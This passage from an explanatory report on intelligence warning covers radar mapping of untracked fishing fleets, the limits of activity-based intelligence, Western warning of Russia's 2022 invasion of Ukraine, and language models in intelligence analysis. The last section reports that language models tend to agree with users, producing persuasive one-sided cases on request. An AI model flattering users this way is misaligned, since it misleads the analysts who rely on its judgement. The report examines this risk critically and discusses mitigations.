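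The program also needed a minimum score for pairing a ship with a radar detection. It would pair unrelated ships and detections if the minimum were too low, and label broadcasting ships as untracked if it were too high. The researchers calculated that about 17 million appearances of broadcasting ships should have been detectable in the images, and chose the minimum that produced that many matches. This keeps the total realistic even when individual pairings are wrong, so the method is better at estimating how much of a fleet is untracked than at proving that a particular ship is untracked.

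A final network classified each vessel as fishing or not, using its length and maps of its surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port. It was right about 90% of the time on test data.

### How reliable the map is

To measure recall, the researchers checked whether the program found ships that had broadcast within two minutes of an image. It detected more than 95% of those over 50 metres long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but the rate fell steeply for smaller vessels. Untracked boats may be harder to detect than the ships in this test, because wood and fibreglass reflect radar less strongly than metal.

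False alarms were harder to measure because nobody has a record of where ships are absent. The researchers examined 150 million square kilometres of images from quiet waters where most ships broadcast reliably, and found 5.4 unmatched detections per 10,000 square kilometres. Even if all of these were false, the same rate worldwide would make only about 2% of detections false. But false alarms could outnumber real ships in a nearly empty stretch of sea.

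### What the map revealed

Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels. At any moment, about 30,000 of the 63,300 vessels in the mapped area were untracked. A missing signal is weak evidence of wrongdoing by itself, because many of these vessels were untracked for innocent reasons. Rules on carrying AIS vary by country and vessel size, satellites receive the signals poorly in some busy waters, and some governments restrict data from receivers on land.

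Paolo and colleagues made their most surprising discovery off the west coast of the Korean Peninsula. Earlier research had found extensive illegal fishing to the east, but most of the undisclosed fishing was in the west. From 2017 to 2019 those waters had the densest fishing activity in the world, about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. The number peaked each May, while China's own waters were closed to fishing, and fell by 85% after North Korea shut its borders during the pandemic. Governments in the region may have known about the fleet, but no public map had shown it. The first images were about seven years old when the study appeared, so nearly all of the delay in informing the public came from the time it took to notice the fleet in them.

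The researchers also mapped fixed structures, which are closer to the buildups a warning system would look for. As GeoWATCH did with its yearly pictures, they merged six months of radar images at a time into one median image, which removes most ships. A network then used radar and optical images to separate wind turbines from oil platforms and other objects, with 98.9% accuracy on test data. By the end of 2021 there were about 28,000 structures, of which 48% were turbines and 38% oil structures in the main producing areas. The number of turbines in China had grown by 900% since 2017, well ahead of the International Energy Agency's projections.

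This was a large industrial expansion that had exceeded forecasts, although it was not secret. The method would still be slow as a warning system, because a new structure affects the median only once it is present in more than half the images. It would have to stand for about three months before it appeared on the map. The filter that removes fixed objects from the ship data also removes vessels anchored for a long time, which could include an invasion fleet waiting for orders.

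These results cover 2017 to 2021, and tracking may have changed since. One of the two Sentinel-1 satellites failed in December 2021, which lengthened the standard interval between passes from 6 days to 12. The researchers expected two replacements and NISAR, a radar mission run by NASA and India's space agency, to extend the map. All three have since reached orbit.

### What joining sources adds

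A second source can change how an analyst interprets the first. Joint Force Quarterly illustrates this with the chemical attack in Syria on 21 August 2013. The White House later said that in the three days before the attack, US agencies had collected human reports, intercepts and images associated with preparations. An imagery analyst might have seen only routine activity at the site, but the same activity could have looked like preparation if the analyst had known of an intercepted order. This scenario was constructed in hindsight and does not show that ABI would have worked.

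Analysts could also look for missing records on land, as the ship study did at sea. They could compare new construction with building permits and list the sites that have none. As with ships, the list would be of little use in countries where many legitimate builders leave no public record.

### Three ways it goes wrong

The first kind of error comes from records that differ slightly in time or place. A ship travelling at 10 knots covers about 1.5 kilometres in five minutes, so if it broadcast its position five minutes before a radar image, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 7.5 square kilometres. In the crowded waters west of Korea, that circle would contain 0.3 other vessels on average. If the gap were half an hour, the circle would contain about 11. Moving cars on coastal roads can also appear to be at sea in radar images, so the researchers excluded about 1% of detections.

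Analysts can also mistakenly count one report several times. Suppose the odds that a site is a weapons plant are 1 to 100, and an informant's tip is five times as likely if the site is a plant as if it isn't. The tip raises the probability to just under 5%. But if the same tip also arrives through a newspaper and a foreign agency, an analyst who treats all three reports as independent will put the probability at 56%. This mistake is easier to make when analysts treat every source alike, unless the database records where each report originated. Joint Force Quarterly acknowledges that analysts must consider how their sources are related.

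The third problem is chance coincidences, which increase with the amount of data. If each kind of record, such as a radio signal or a delivery, appears in a given 1-kilometre-wide square on 1% of days, independently of the others, then two particular kinds will coincide in that square on one day in 10,000 on average. In a region of 10,000 such squares, that is about one coincidence a day. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs among *k* kinds of record, so the number of coincidences rises quickly as more kinds are added.

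| Kinds of record | Pairs | Chance coincidences of two kinds per day | Chance coincidences of three kinds per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 190 | 190 | 11 |
| 179 | 15,931 | 15,931 | about 9,400 |

Real activity clusters along roads and in towns, which makes chance coincidences even more common. At sea, Paolo and colleagues found half of all vessel activity in less than 3% of the mapped squares. If two kinds of record on land were that concentrated in the same places, they would coincide by chance more than eight times as often as in the table.

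The textbook argues that ABI becomes more powerful as data grows because correlations become more likely. Meaningless correlations also become more likely, and the textbook concedes that analysts will find many of them. It recommends ruling them out by comparing other attributes, as the ship study did with length. Analysts can also wait for coincidences to recur. With ten kinds of record, chance would produce coincidences on at least three days of a month in only about three of the 10,000 squares, but waiting for this extra certainty shortens the warning by weeks.

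### The evidence and the critics

There is little public evidence that ABI has revealed an unknown military or industrial buildup. Its documented successes are mostly against bomb networks, and the textbook draws its examples entirely from public information because real operations are secret. That secrecy may hide failures as well as successes. Researchers did discover the untracked fleet off Korea by similar means, but they were looking for ships and knew how ships appear on radar, so their work was closer to search than to discovery in the textbook's sense.

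Practitioners have also had contentious debates over the definition of ABI, according to Trajectory's *Activity-Based Intelligence in Mixed Reality*, and a former senior CIA official told the same magazine in 2012 that the idea was not new. This makes it hard to tell whether a success is due to the method or to analysts who would have combined their sources anyway. Mark Lowenthal, who runs a training company for intelligence analysts, warned that they could rely too heavily on ABI unless they learned its limits. Even in Afghanistan, where sensors were plentiful, a timely picture combining several sources was rare, according to Joint Force Quarterly.

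Chamayou raises a deeper objection in *Oceanic Enemy*, a critique of searching data for terrorists, where he questions whether any algorithm could recognise an intention from behaviour. He thinks analysts trained in the Cold War wrongly compared people who plan violence to submarines, because such people give off no signal like the constant, unavoidable sound of a submarine's engines.

The objection is weaker for construction, because anyone building a factory has to move earth, bring in materials and supply power. Software can look for these activities without knowing the builder's intentions. ABI analysts could also combine their other records with the site descriptions that Ramirez and colleagues want language models to write. But as with the Chinese silos, this evidence would not show what a site is for, since a weapons plant and an ordinary factory may both receive transformers and lorries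 at night.

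## Russia's buildup against Ukraine in 2021 and 2022

Russia moved large forces towards Ukraine in spring 2021, withdrew most of them, built up again in the autumn and invaded on 24 February 2022. An armoured column has a much more obvious use than a factory, and Russia did little to hide its troops. American and British agencies soon saw the forces gathering, but they needed months to judge whether President Vladimir Putin would use them. Several allied governments that saw similar images doubted that he would until the last days before the invasion.

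### The spring deployment

In April 2021 Russia held what it called a "surprise check" of its forces in the south and west. Ukrainian sources estimated that as many as 80,000 troops took part (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024, *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*). Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, called the buildup the largest concentration on Ukraine's borders since 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. According to *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College history (Jones, 2026), Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, thought Putin was considering some military action, possibly a limited incursion.

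Most American officials saw the deployment as pressure. *Open-eyed yet Cautious* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of them calling it "a way to test Western resolve". President Joe Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June, and the White House believed the crisis had passed.

Most of the soldiers returned to their bases, but some troops and equipment stayed near the border. US agencies realised this would help Russia mobilise quickly later, according to The Intercept (2022). Russia had in effect shortened its build time before the second buildup began.

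### The autumn return

In September Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise, Zapad-21. Analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency noticed that it was larger than the previous year's exercise and had a different mix of forces. When Zapad-21 ended, important units stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition.

By mid-October, Biden's advisers could show him maps of a Russian plan to attack on several fronts in winter, when frozen ground would support tanks. Jones writes that the briefing drew on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. The images could show where the forces were, but knowledge of the plan to seize Kyiv and replace Ukraine's government must have come largely from the intercepts and human sources.

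The public could follow much of the buildup too. Maxar sold satellite images of the camps, and people posted videos of military equipment on social media. On 3 December The Washington Post published a declassified US document with satellite photographs. The document estimated that about 70,000 troops were near the border and predicted that Russia could assemble up to 175,000 for an offensive in early 2022. Estonia's foreign intelligence service later estimated the force at more than 150,000 troops and judged that it would be ready from the second half of February.

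In mid-February 2022 Russia said it was withdrawing some units. On 16 February US and NATO officials said the units were not returning to base, and US officials said Russia had recently added perhaps 7,000 troops. By then governments could check a claim about troop movements within days.

### A radar image and a traffic jam

The best-documented detection in the final hours came from students at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, where Jeffrey Lewis had worked on the Chinese silo fields. One of them, Tricia White, describes it in *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war* (White, 2022).

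On 22 February another student, Steven De La Fuente, noticed a Russian unit in a Capella Space radar image. Its vehicles stood in formation just off a highway, and the soldiers were not setting up camp. White then found a TikTok video of the unit on the road with many armoured vehicles.

The next day a third student, John Ford, wondered whether military movements might disrupt traffic. He opened Google Maps a little after 5 p.m. in California, just after 3 a.m. in Kyiv, and found a traffic jam where the unit had been, near the Russian city of Belgorod. Lewis announced on Twitter that someone was on the move. The students watched the jam extend slowly towards the border, and about an hour later Putin announced a "special military operation". (Vice's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* puts the announcement hours before the jam, but White was in the room.)

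Google estimates traffic from the location and speed of Android phones. Lewis told Vice that the phones almost certainly belonged to civilians blocked by the convoy, not to Russian soldiers. He also said the jam would have meant little without the radar image, since any road can have a jam. From the image, the students knew which road mattered and what was probably on it.

This gave at most about an hour's warning. US officials had already given Ukraine's foreign minister a more specific warning on the evening of 22 February, naming the units ready to attack, their targets and the order of events. Clearing that intelligence for release took 15 minutes.

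### What automated analysis contributed

Google's traffic software, built for drivers, is the only automated analysis these accounts clearly document. It turned signals from many phones into a red line on a map, but a person had to notice the line and connect it with the army. Lewis told Vice that his group's data on normal patterns is so rich that "any deviation is immediately caught", but in this case a student caught the deviation because he was curious enough to look.

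Jones credits the government's warning to intercepts, human sources, satellite images and reconnaissance flights, and does not mention automated image analysis in the months before the invasion. This omission is weak evidence that agencies did not use such software, because they could have used it secretly. But Maven's algorithms still performed poorly with tanks and snow when the invasion began, so they probably added little to the count of Russian armour that winter.

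### Gathering, able to invade, going to invade

The warning involved three separate judgements. The dates below are approximate because officials reached each one at different times and Britain has published less about its judgements.

| Judgement | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Forces were gathering | April 2021, and again in September | April 2021, and again in the autumn |
| They could invade | Mid-October 2021, once the planned force had assembled | By about the end of October 2021 |
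| They would invade | Some leaders in October and November, many senior officials by early January, the CIA in February 2022 | Autumn 2021, with no exact date published |

The second judgement was partly a forecast. In October the agencies knew what force Russia planned to assemble, but much of it had yet to arrive. The White House did not say that Russia had enough troops in place until 11 February.

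The third judgement has the widest range of dates. General Paul Nakasone, who ran the US National Security Agency, said in Politico's oral history *'Something Was Badly Wrong'* (2023) that he was convinced by 11 October. William Burns, the CIA's director, visited Moscow in early November and left believing that Putin had already decided. Yet The Intercept reports that the CIA issued classified assessments in December and January saying that Putin had not yet committed. It also reports that the intelligence community became convinced only in February. Biden said publicly on 18 February that he was convinced.

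These accounts are easier to reconcile if "would invade" had two meanings. Given Putin's plans and preparations, someone could reasonably expect him to attack while believing that he had not given the order. Gustafson and colleagues think the agencies were right that he would decide at the last minute. The Intercept's account leaves open the possibility that he decided earlier without their knowing. If he waited until February, no agency could have detected his decision in December, just as nobody could have detected the Soviet decision to invade Czechoslovakia before it was made on 18 August 1968.

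Secrecy within Russia made its intentions harder to judge. US analysts were puzzled to find that field commanders had not received the war plans and that troops arriving near the border did not know they might be about to fight. Intercepts from those units could have suggested an exercise, because many of the soldiers apparently believed they were on one.

Predicting the date of the invasion was even harder. Officials suggested 20 January, then 16 February, then some time before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February. The last two were wrong by only days, but each missed date gave sceptics another reason to doubt the warning. Gustafson and colleagues note that once an army is in position, its leaders may need to give the order only a few hours before it attacks.

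### Signs that it was more than an exercise

Analysts could not tell from troop numbers alone whether Russia planned to invade, because a convincing threat would also require many troops. The most useful signs were things an exercise would not normally need.

| Sign | When it became known | Why an exercise explains it poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment left near the border | After the April 2021 deployment | Units usually take their equipment home |
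| Units and ammunition still in Belarus | After Zapad-21 | The exercise had finished |
| Stocks of munitions and food at troop locations | October 2021 | They prepare an army for a longer operation |
| Supporting units to sustain an invasion | During the buildup | Combat units are enough for a show of force |
| Field hospitals and blood supplies | Made public on 28 January 2022 | Exercises cause few casualties |
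| Armoured vehicles in formation beside a highway | 22 February 2022 | A unit that plans to stay sets up camp |

Satellites could photograph several of these signs, including the supporting units and the formation by the highway. They could also show a hospital tent, but not whether it held blood supplies.

Even blood supplies could have been part of an elaborate bluff. In the autumn, Pentagon analysts warned that the deployment was much larger and more expensive than a bluff would require. Their argument was strong, but it assumed they knew how much Putin would spend on a threat.

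Bayes' rule, explained in the section on China's silos, shows why signs such as blood supplies mattered more than a faster count of tanks. Suppose an analyst thinks an invasion and a bluff are equally likely, and that blood supplies are five times as likely to appear before an invasion as during a bluff. Learning of the supplies raises the probability of invasion from 50% to 83%. If the same number of tanks would appear in both cases, counting them leaves the probability at 50%, however fast the count is.

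### Why allies disagreed

France's military intelligence service had seen the buildup clearly since Zapad-21, according to General Jacques Langlade de Montgros, who later became its head. Its analysts doubted Russia would invade because they thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They expected Russia to wait for better weather if it did attack. Gustafson and colleagues describe this as mirror imaging, the mistake of assuming that an adversary reasons as you would. The service changed its assessment the evening before the attack because of intelligence from NATO allies.

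Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January 2022 that Russia was prepared to attack but had not decided to. This was close to the CIA's position at the time. The CIA changed its assessment in February, but Kahl reportedly told CIA director William Burns shortly before the invasion that it would not happen. Kahl was in Ukraine when it began, and special forces reportedly had to rescue him.

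The number of Russian troops also seemed a reason to doubt an invasion in November 2021. French and German officials told a NATO meeting that the forces then present would struggle to occupy Ukraine, and they were probably right. But the American warning depended on intelligence about troops that had not yet arrived, and the United States withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources. Many Europeans also remembered its false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war.

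HCSS's *Blinded by Bias*, based on 44 interviews with senior officials, concludes that bias left Western policymakers unprepared. Bias clearly mattered, but so did access to intelligence. Britain and Canada belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Sweijs and colleagues say the alliance's pooled intelligence gave members a fuller picture. France and Germany, which are not members, may therefore have had similar images without all the evidence that explained them.

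Ukraine's government was divided over whether Russia would invade. On 20 November Kyrylo Budanov, its military intelligence chief, said publicly that Russia would attack in January or February. President Volodymyr Zelensky thought an invasion would be irrational and complained that American warnings lacked detail. He also feared that preparing openly for war would cause panic and damage the economy. The invasion scare cost more than $15 billion, by one set of estimates.

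Ukrainian planners expected any main attack to come in the eastern Donbas region, where fighting had continued since 2014. They knew about the Russian forces north of Kyiv but mistook them for a diversion, partly because they thought the ground there was unsuitable for an offensive. Russia therefore outnumbered the defenders in the north by 12 to 1 when the invasion began.

### Publishing the intelligence

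The US government normally keeps such warnings secret, but Biden ordered officials to declassify some of them, hoping to persuade allies and expose any excuse for war that Russia invented. An interagency team proposed what to release, and intelligence experts decided what they could disclose without revealing their sources.

The 3 December document was the first test. Much of its information was already available elsewhere, but officials wanted to publish it "with U.S. government branding", according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). Outsiders could check the troop locations against commercial images, which made the warning more credible.

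Later releases described Russian plans, which satellites could not confirm. On 14 January the Pentagon said Russia had positioned operatives to stage an attack on its own side and blame Ukraine. On 3 February the State Department said Russia planned a video with fake corpses and actors posing as mourners. Publishing these details risked helping Russia work out how the United States had obtained them.

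NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the alliance had hoped that exposing Russia's pretexts would reduce the risk of invasion (Stars and Stripes, 2022). Blinken believed the releases had delayed the attack, though nobody can test that. Gustafson and colleagues argue that governments should never rely on publishing intelligence to deter an assault. There is a stronger case that publishing it helped allies respond faster once the war began. NDU Press (2023) reaches that conclusion but notes that the overall effect is still debated.

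### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

American officials expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's national security council, recalled hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. US officials reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. One American forecast put Russian military deaths at 3,000 to 10,000, but by August 2023 US officials privately estimated 120,000 Russian dead.

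General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. The recent collapse of Afghanistan's government may have made analysts pessimistic about another American partner. They had also overestimated Russia's military reforms. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* calls expert judgements of the two armies "wildly at variance with reality" and criticises how certain leading analysts were of them.

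Satellites can help analysts count tanks, but morale, training and command are much harder to observe before a battle. Better software for counting equipment could have made the mistake worse by giving analysts more confidence in Russia's numerical advantage. Some critics think a better forecast would have led governments to send Ukraine more weapons sooner.

French analysts judged more accurately how much Russia would lose in a war, but they wrongly concluded that it would not invade because they assumed Putin understood this too. Russian forces brought supplies for about four days and packed dress uniforms for a parade, which suggests that their leaders expected an easy victory. To predict the invasion, analysts had to estimate what Putin believed about Ukraine, even where he was mistaken.

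### How much time faster image analysis could have saved

The CIA concluded in February 2022 that Putin would invade, about five months after Zapad-21 took place in mid-September 2021. If it took three days to deliver each new set of images, find the Russian units and count them, software that did all of this instantly would have brought the conclusion forward by at most three days, or about 2% of those five months. It could have saved less time, because the agencies were waiting for evidence of a decision that Putin may not yet have made.

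Faster analysis would have been more useful for the first two judgements. It might have shown sooner which units stayed behind after an exercise and given analysts more time to study Russia's intentions. But the published accounts do not suggest that a backlog of images delayed the American warning.

Warning time depended much more on which judgement governments would act on. If the buildup began in mid-September and Russia had enough forces in place by 11 February, it took about five months. Governments that acted on the mid-October assessment had about four months of warning, while those that waited for proof of Putin's decision had almost none.

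The United States began preparing before its agencies agreed on the third judgement. Biden approved $200 million in military aid to Ukraine in December, and by Christmas officials had drafted a plan for responding to an invasion. After about a month of briefings, the NATO allies that doubted the American analysis agreed to start planning in case it was right.

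## Language models in intelligence analysis

Most of the software described so far finds objects or flags changes. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to write, translate and answer questions, might also help analysts judge what a buildup is for, a step that took months in the cases of China's silos and Russia's army. By late 2026 intelligence agencies were using AI to translate, summarise and draft, which can save a lot of reading. There is much less evidence that language models can recognise the purpose of an unfamiliar site, and they scored poorly in two 2026 tests on satellite images.

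### What agencies use them for

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The projects included translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), nobody at the agency helped write the report. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) does not give the report's subject or any measure of its accuracy.

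Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all the CIA's analytic software within two years. They would draft key judgements, edit text, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for people to review. He said officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. OSIRIS, a CIA system, already summarises public information and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

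The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, uses software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages. This helps analysts sort millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant few. In 1968, intercepted conversations about Czechoslovakia were so numerous that they confused even experienced analysts. Such software could relieve that kind of backlog. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster", though no time saving has been measured yet.

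NGA is looking for recruits with AI skills and retraining its current staff, according to *Want to join NGA?* (Novelly, 2026). In March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, was drafting a policy framework to speed up AI adoption across all of them, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI by 2024, Semafor reports.

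Maven Smart System's language-model functions are among the best documented. CSIS, relying on documents written by Palantir, describes three tools: one answers questions about files that users upload, another provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own data and software, and a third lets people build functions without writing code. In March 2026 Palantir also described feeding detections from an outside program into Maven, where a language model could answer questions about them. A user might ask which bases have more vehicles than last month, and the language model would not have to recognise the vehicles because the outside program would already have done so.

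### From a question to a finished report

The workflow below combines the US agencies' published rules with the usual design of systems that search documents before answering. Suppose an analyst wants to know what someone is building in the remote valley described in the section on activity-based intelligence. The records included a new road, a customs form for a transformer, an unfamiliar radio signal and a newspaper story about lorries at night.

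The system first searches for relevant records. It has already cut its documents into passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It converts the analyst's question in the same way and scores each passage:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. The score compares the vectors' directions, and a value near 1 means the question and passage are close in meaning. The program passes the highest-scoring passages to the language model, leaving out any the analyst isn't cleared to read.

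Missing a record at this stage weakens all the later analysis. If the search has a 90% chance of finding each of the four records, it finds all four only 66% of the time. It is most likely to miss the customs form, which may give the address of a freight depot in another town.

The model then drafts an answer and links each statement to a passage. Because it generates likely text, it may add a plausible detail that none of the passages contains, such as the transformer's capacity.

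The next step is to check the sources. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires a numbered reference for every source that a finished report cites directly. Federal News Network describes a further standard that sets out how analysts must cite public and commercial data, including services powered by AI. Software can quickly confirm that a document exists and contains the quoted words. It is harder to establish that the document supports the claim, or that a newspaper story and a later blog post don't both rely on the same person's account.

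Finally, the analyst considers other explanations, such as a mine or a dam, and decides how confident to be. Managers and other agencies then review the text. The Cipher Brief notes that an analyst may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds but still wait hours or days for coordination, source validation or approval. If reading and drafting take 10 hours and the remaining steps take 48, software that did the reading and drafting instantly would shorten the process by about 17%.

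### The claim of a fivefold gain

An unnamed NGA official in Manson's book estimates that language models raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day fivefold, to 5,000 (see the section on Maven).

The official gave no method for the estimate. It is unclear which tasks the models sped up, how many people took part, whether the targets were already on a list, and how many errors the faster process produced. The strikes on Iran do not confirm the estimate, because they averaged far fewer than 5,000 a day, though aircraft and munitions may have limited the number.

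At 5,000 targets a day, the system would approve one every 17 seconds. Having one person check each target for ten minutes would take about 104 eight-hour shifts a day. The gain might therefore depend on checking each target very little. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of how quickly an analyst could work out what an unfamiliar factory makes.

CSIS describes another function that could matter more for warning. Maven includes a library of policies that staff can search with a language model to help decide what they may share with allies, a process CSIS calls notoriously slow. In 2021 France and Germany had images of Russia's forces but not all the evidence that explained them. Faster clearance might have helped those governments reach a judgement sooner, although the United States also withheld some evidence to protect its sources.

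### Tests on satellite images

In *RICapBench*, Wang, Xu and Tan (2026) gave 15 models satellite and drone images and asked them to find the objects and describe each one, with no hint about what to look for. An analyst taking a first look at an unfamiliar site faces much the same task. The test set had 1,930 images containing 16,605 labelled objects, such as aircraft, ships and vehicles. The researchers scored how well each model located the objects (*L*), described their appearance (*D*) and stated their position relative to their surroundings (*S*), and combined the three:

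overall score = ∛(*L* × *D* × *S*)

Scores are out of 100. A model that misses most of the objects gets a low overall score even if it describes the rest well. The researchers trained 12 of the models on examples of the task before testing them. They tested the other three, which were large commercial models, without this training.

| Model | Trained on the task | Locating | Describing | Relations | Overall |
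|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocateAnything | yes | 44.50 | 30.52 | 23.40 | 31.68 |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) | yes | 24.63 | 32.34 | 27.15 | 27.86 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | no | 21.59 | 18.87 | 4.97 | 12.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | no | 17.47 | 14.59 | 5.37 | 11.10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | no | 6.58 | 16.61 | 5.98 | 8.68 |

The overall scores probably understate what commercial models can do. The description scores compare a model's wording with reference captions, and the trained models had learned to write in that style. Qwen3.8-Max ranked third of the 15 at locating objects, without any task-specific training. Neither GPT-6-Luna nor Gemini 3.8 Flash is its maker's strongest model.

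The models are nonetheless weak at locating objects. Even the best scored under 45, and all of them did worst in scenes crowded with small objects, such as a vehicle park seen from orbit. Three models designed for satellite and aerial images all scored below 6 at locating. These results favour the arrangement in Maven, where a specialised detector finds the objects and a language model works from its list. The language model then misses whatever the detector missed, including any type of object that the detector never learned.

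*OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) tested 19 models on a wider range of skills, using 28 tasks and 9,275 images. The models had to describe changes between two dates, infer long-term trends, name a city or climate zone, and match an ordinary photograph of a place to the right radar image. The researchers typically asked each multiple-choice question in five wordings to catch lucky guesses. Guessing among four answers gives a 25% chance of being right once, but only a 0.1% chance of being right all five times.

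The models did well on some questions about a whole scene. They struggled to mark objects precisely, to reason about change over time, and to answer questions that required specialist knowledge. They also did worse on blurred, noisy and radar images. A warning system would face most of these difficulties at once, because it would have to follow construction over months through haze, cloud and changes of sensor. Newer models may do better than those available in March.

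Fu and colleagues also tested models on the questions without the images. On some tasks, these models scored about as well as models that could see the images, so the correct answers came mainly from the wording. An analyst who labels a picture "suspected missile base" and asks what it shows may likewise get an answer that only elaborates on the label.

*OmniEarth*'s location tasks use overhead images, so they do not measure how well a model could identify where a roadside video was filmed. Neither test covers forecasting or a whole investigation, from the first clue to the conclusion.

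Ramirez and colleagues have yet to publish results for their work on construction sites. In earlier work, they trained a model to describe military vehicles in radar images and found that it sometimes invented details. Their next version searched a database for similar labelled images and gave these to the model as a reference. That could help with a common type of building, but the database would hold no close match for a kind of factory that nobody has built before.

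### Errors that matter for warning

A US government strategy for public sources named "inaccuracies and hallucinations" as risks in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). The simplest hallucination is a reference to a document that does not exist. If a model invents 2% of its references, a report with 40 references has a 55% chance of containing at least one invented reference. Software can catch most of these by looking up each document. A reference to a real document that does not support the claim is more dangerous because it passes that check, so a person has to read the document.

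Language models also tend to agree with the user. If an analyst asks for the case that a site is a weapons plant, a model may write a persuasive one even if the site is a warehouse. The answer is then equally likely under both explanations (a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule), so it should not change the analyst's estimate. In early 2022, an analyst convinced that war would be too costly for Russia could have obtained a persuasive essay arguing that Putin would not invade. Analysts can reduce the problem by asking neutral questions, keeping their own view out of the prompt, and requesting the strongest case for each explanation.

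In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Debora Pfaff (2026) of the US National Intelligence University argues that language models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may give these too much weight because they sound authoritative. She also expects that models will pull analysts towards the most common interpretation, and that people under time pressure will accept drafts uncritically. She presents no measurements, but Maven's reviewers have already described a similar problem with detections.

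Pfaff recommends using several models alongside human judgement, which works only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.1% of cases. But if half of each model's errors come from something that misleads them all, such as one widely copied news story, all three will be wrong in about 5% of cases. Adding more models would barely lower that figure. Models trained on much of the same public text are likely to share some errors.

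The agencies already have another reason to use several suppliers. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had supplied Maven's language functions. In early 2026 the company refused to drop restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Ellis said afterwards that the CIA would buy from several companies, so that no single company could constrain it. Using several suppliers protects an agency from losing its tools during a crisis, but their models can still make the same mistake.

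AI-written falsehoods in public sources make this worse, because software can reword one false report thousands of times. In the earlier example of the suspected weapons plant, counting three copies of a tip as independent raised the probability from about 5% to 56%. Counting ten rewritten copies that way would raise the odds to almost 100,000 to 1 in favor. Someone has to trace where each copy got its information, because comparing the wording will not reveal the common origin.

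A builder could also use false text to hide a site. Pabian's example, a circular hotel at Shiraz, was easy to identify because construction websites and local people's photographs showed what it was. Such websites are now easy to fake, and a language model asked to explain an excavation might retrieve the fake ones first and present their explanation as settled. Analysts could still compare the cover story with satellite images, but a well-chosen story would fit the images too.

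### Safeguards and replies

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued in January, holds intelligence agency staff responsible for any analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to reject the AI's findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the information they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. They must also keep outputs traceable to the underlying data "to the maximum extent practicable" and audit their AI systems periodically. Pfaff would go further and have analysts record their prompts, mark which parts a model wrote, and investigate afterwards whether AI had contributed to a mistaken threat assessment.

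These checks take time, and one of the directive's secrecy rules could delay warnings to allies. If a model might reveal classified data it has processed, all its output is classified by default at the highest level of any of that data. A summary of commercial satellite images could therefore be marked highly secret because the same model had also processed intercepts. Staff may apply a lower marking where existing guidance supports it, but someone has to make that decision.

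In response to calls for caution, CIA director John Ratcliffe says that a risk-free approach "doesn't exist" and that the agency has to move fast. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he also promised to correct mistakes along the way. William Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that agencies could become obsolete before they realise it. Ellis answers that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

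Supporters can also point out that people make the same kinds of mistake. French analysts assumed in 2022 that Putin reasoned as they did, and interpreters in 1968 may have missed the stripes on Soviet tanks. The fair comparison is between analysts with AI and analysts without it, working on the same evidence under the same deadline. Mistakes are easier to correct in some tasks than in others. Analysts may discover a bad translation within days, but if a model wrongly classifies a hidden factory as a warehouse, they may not find out until the factory is in use.

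As a compromise, an agency could send out a provisional alert, marked as machine-written, within minutes and finish checking its sources afterwards. The alert could trigger a closer satellite image, which wastes little if the alert is wrong, while a decision to mobilise troops would wait for the finished report.

### Judging purpose and intention

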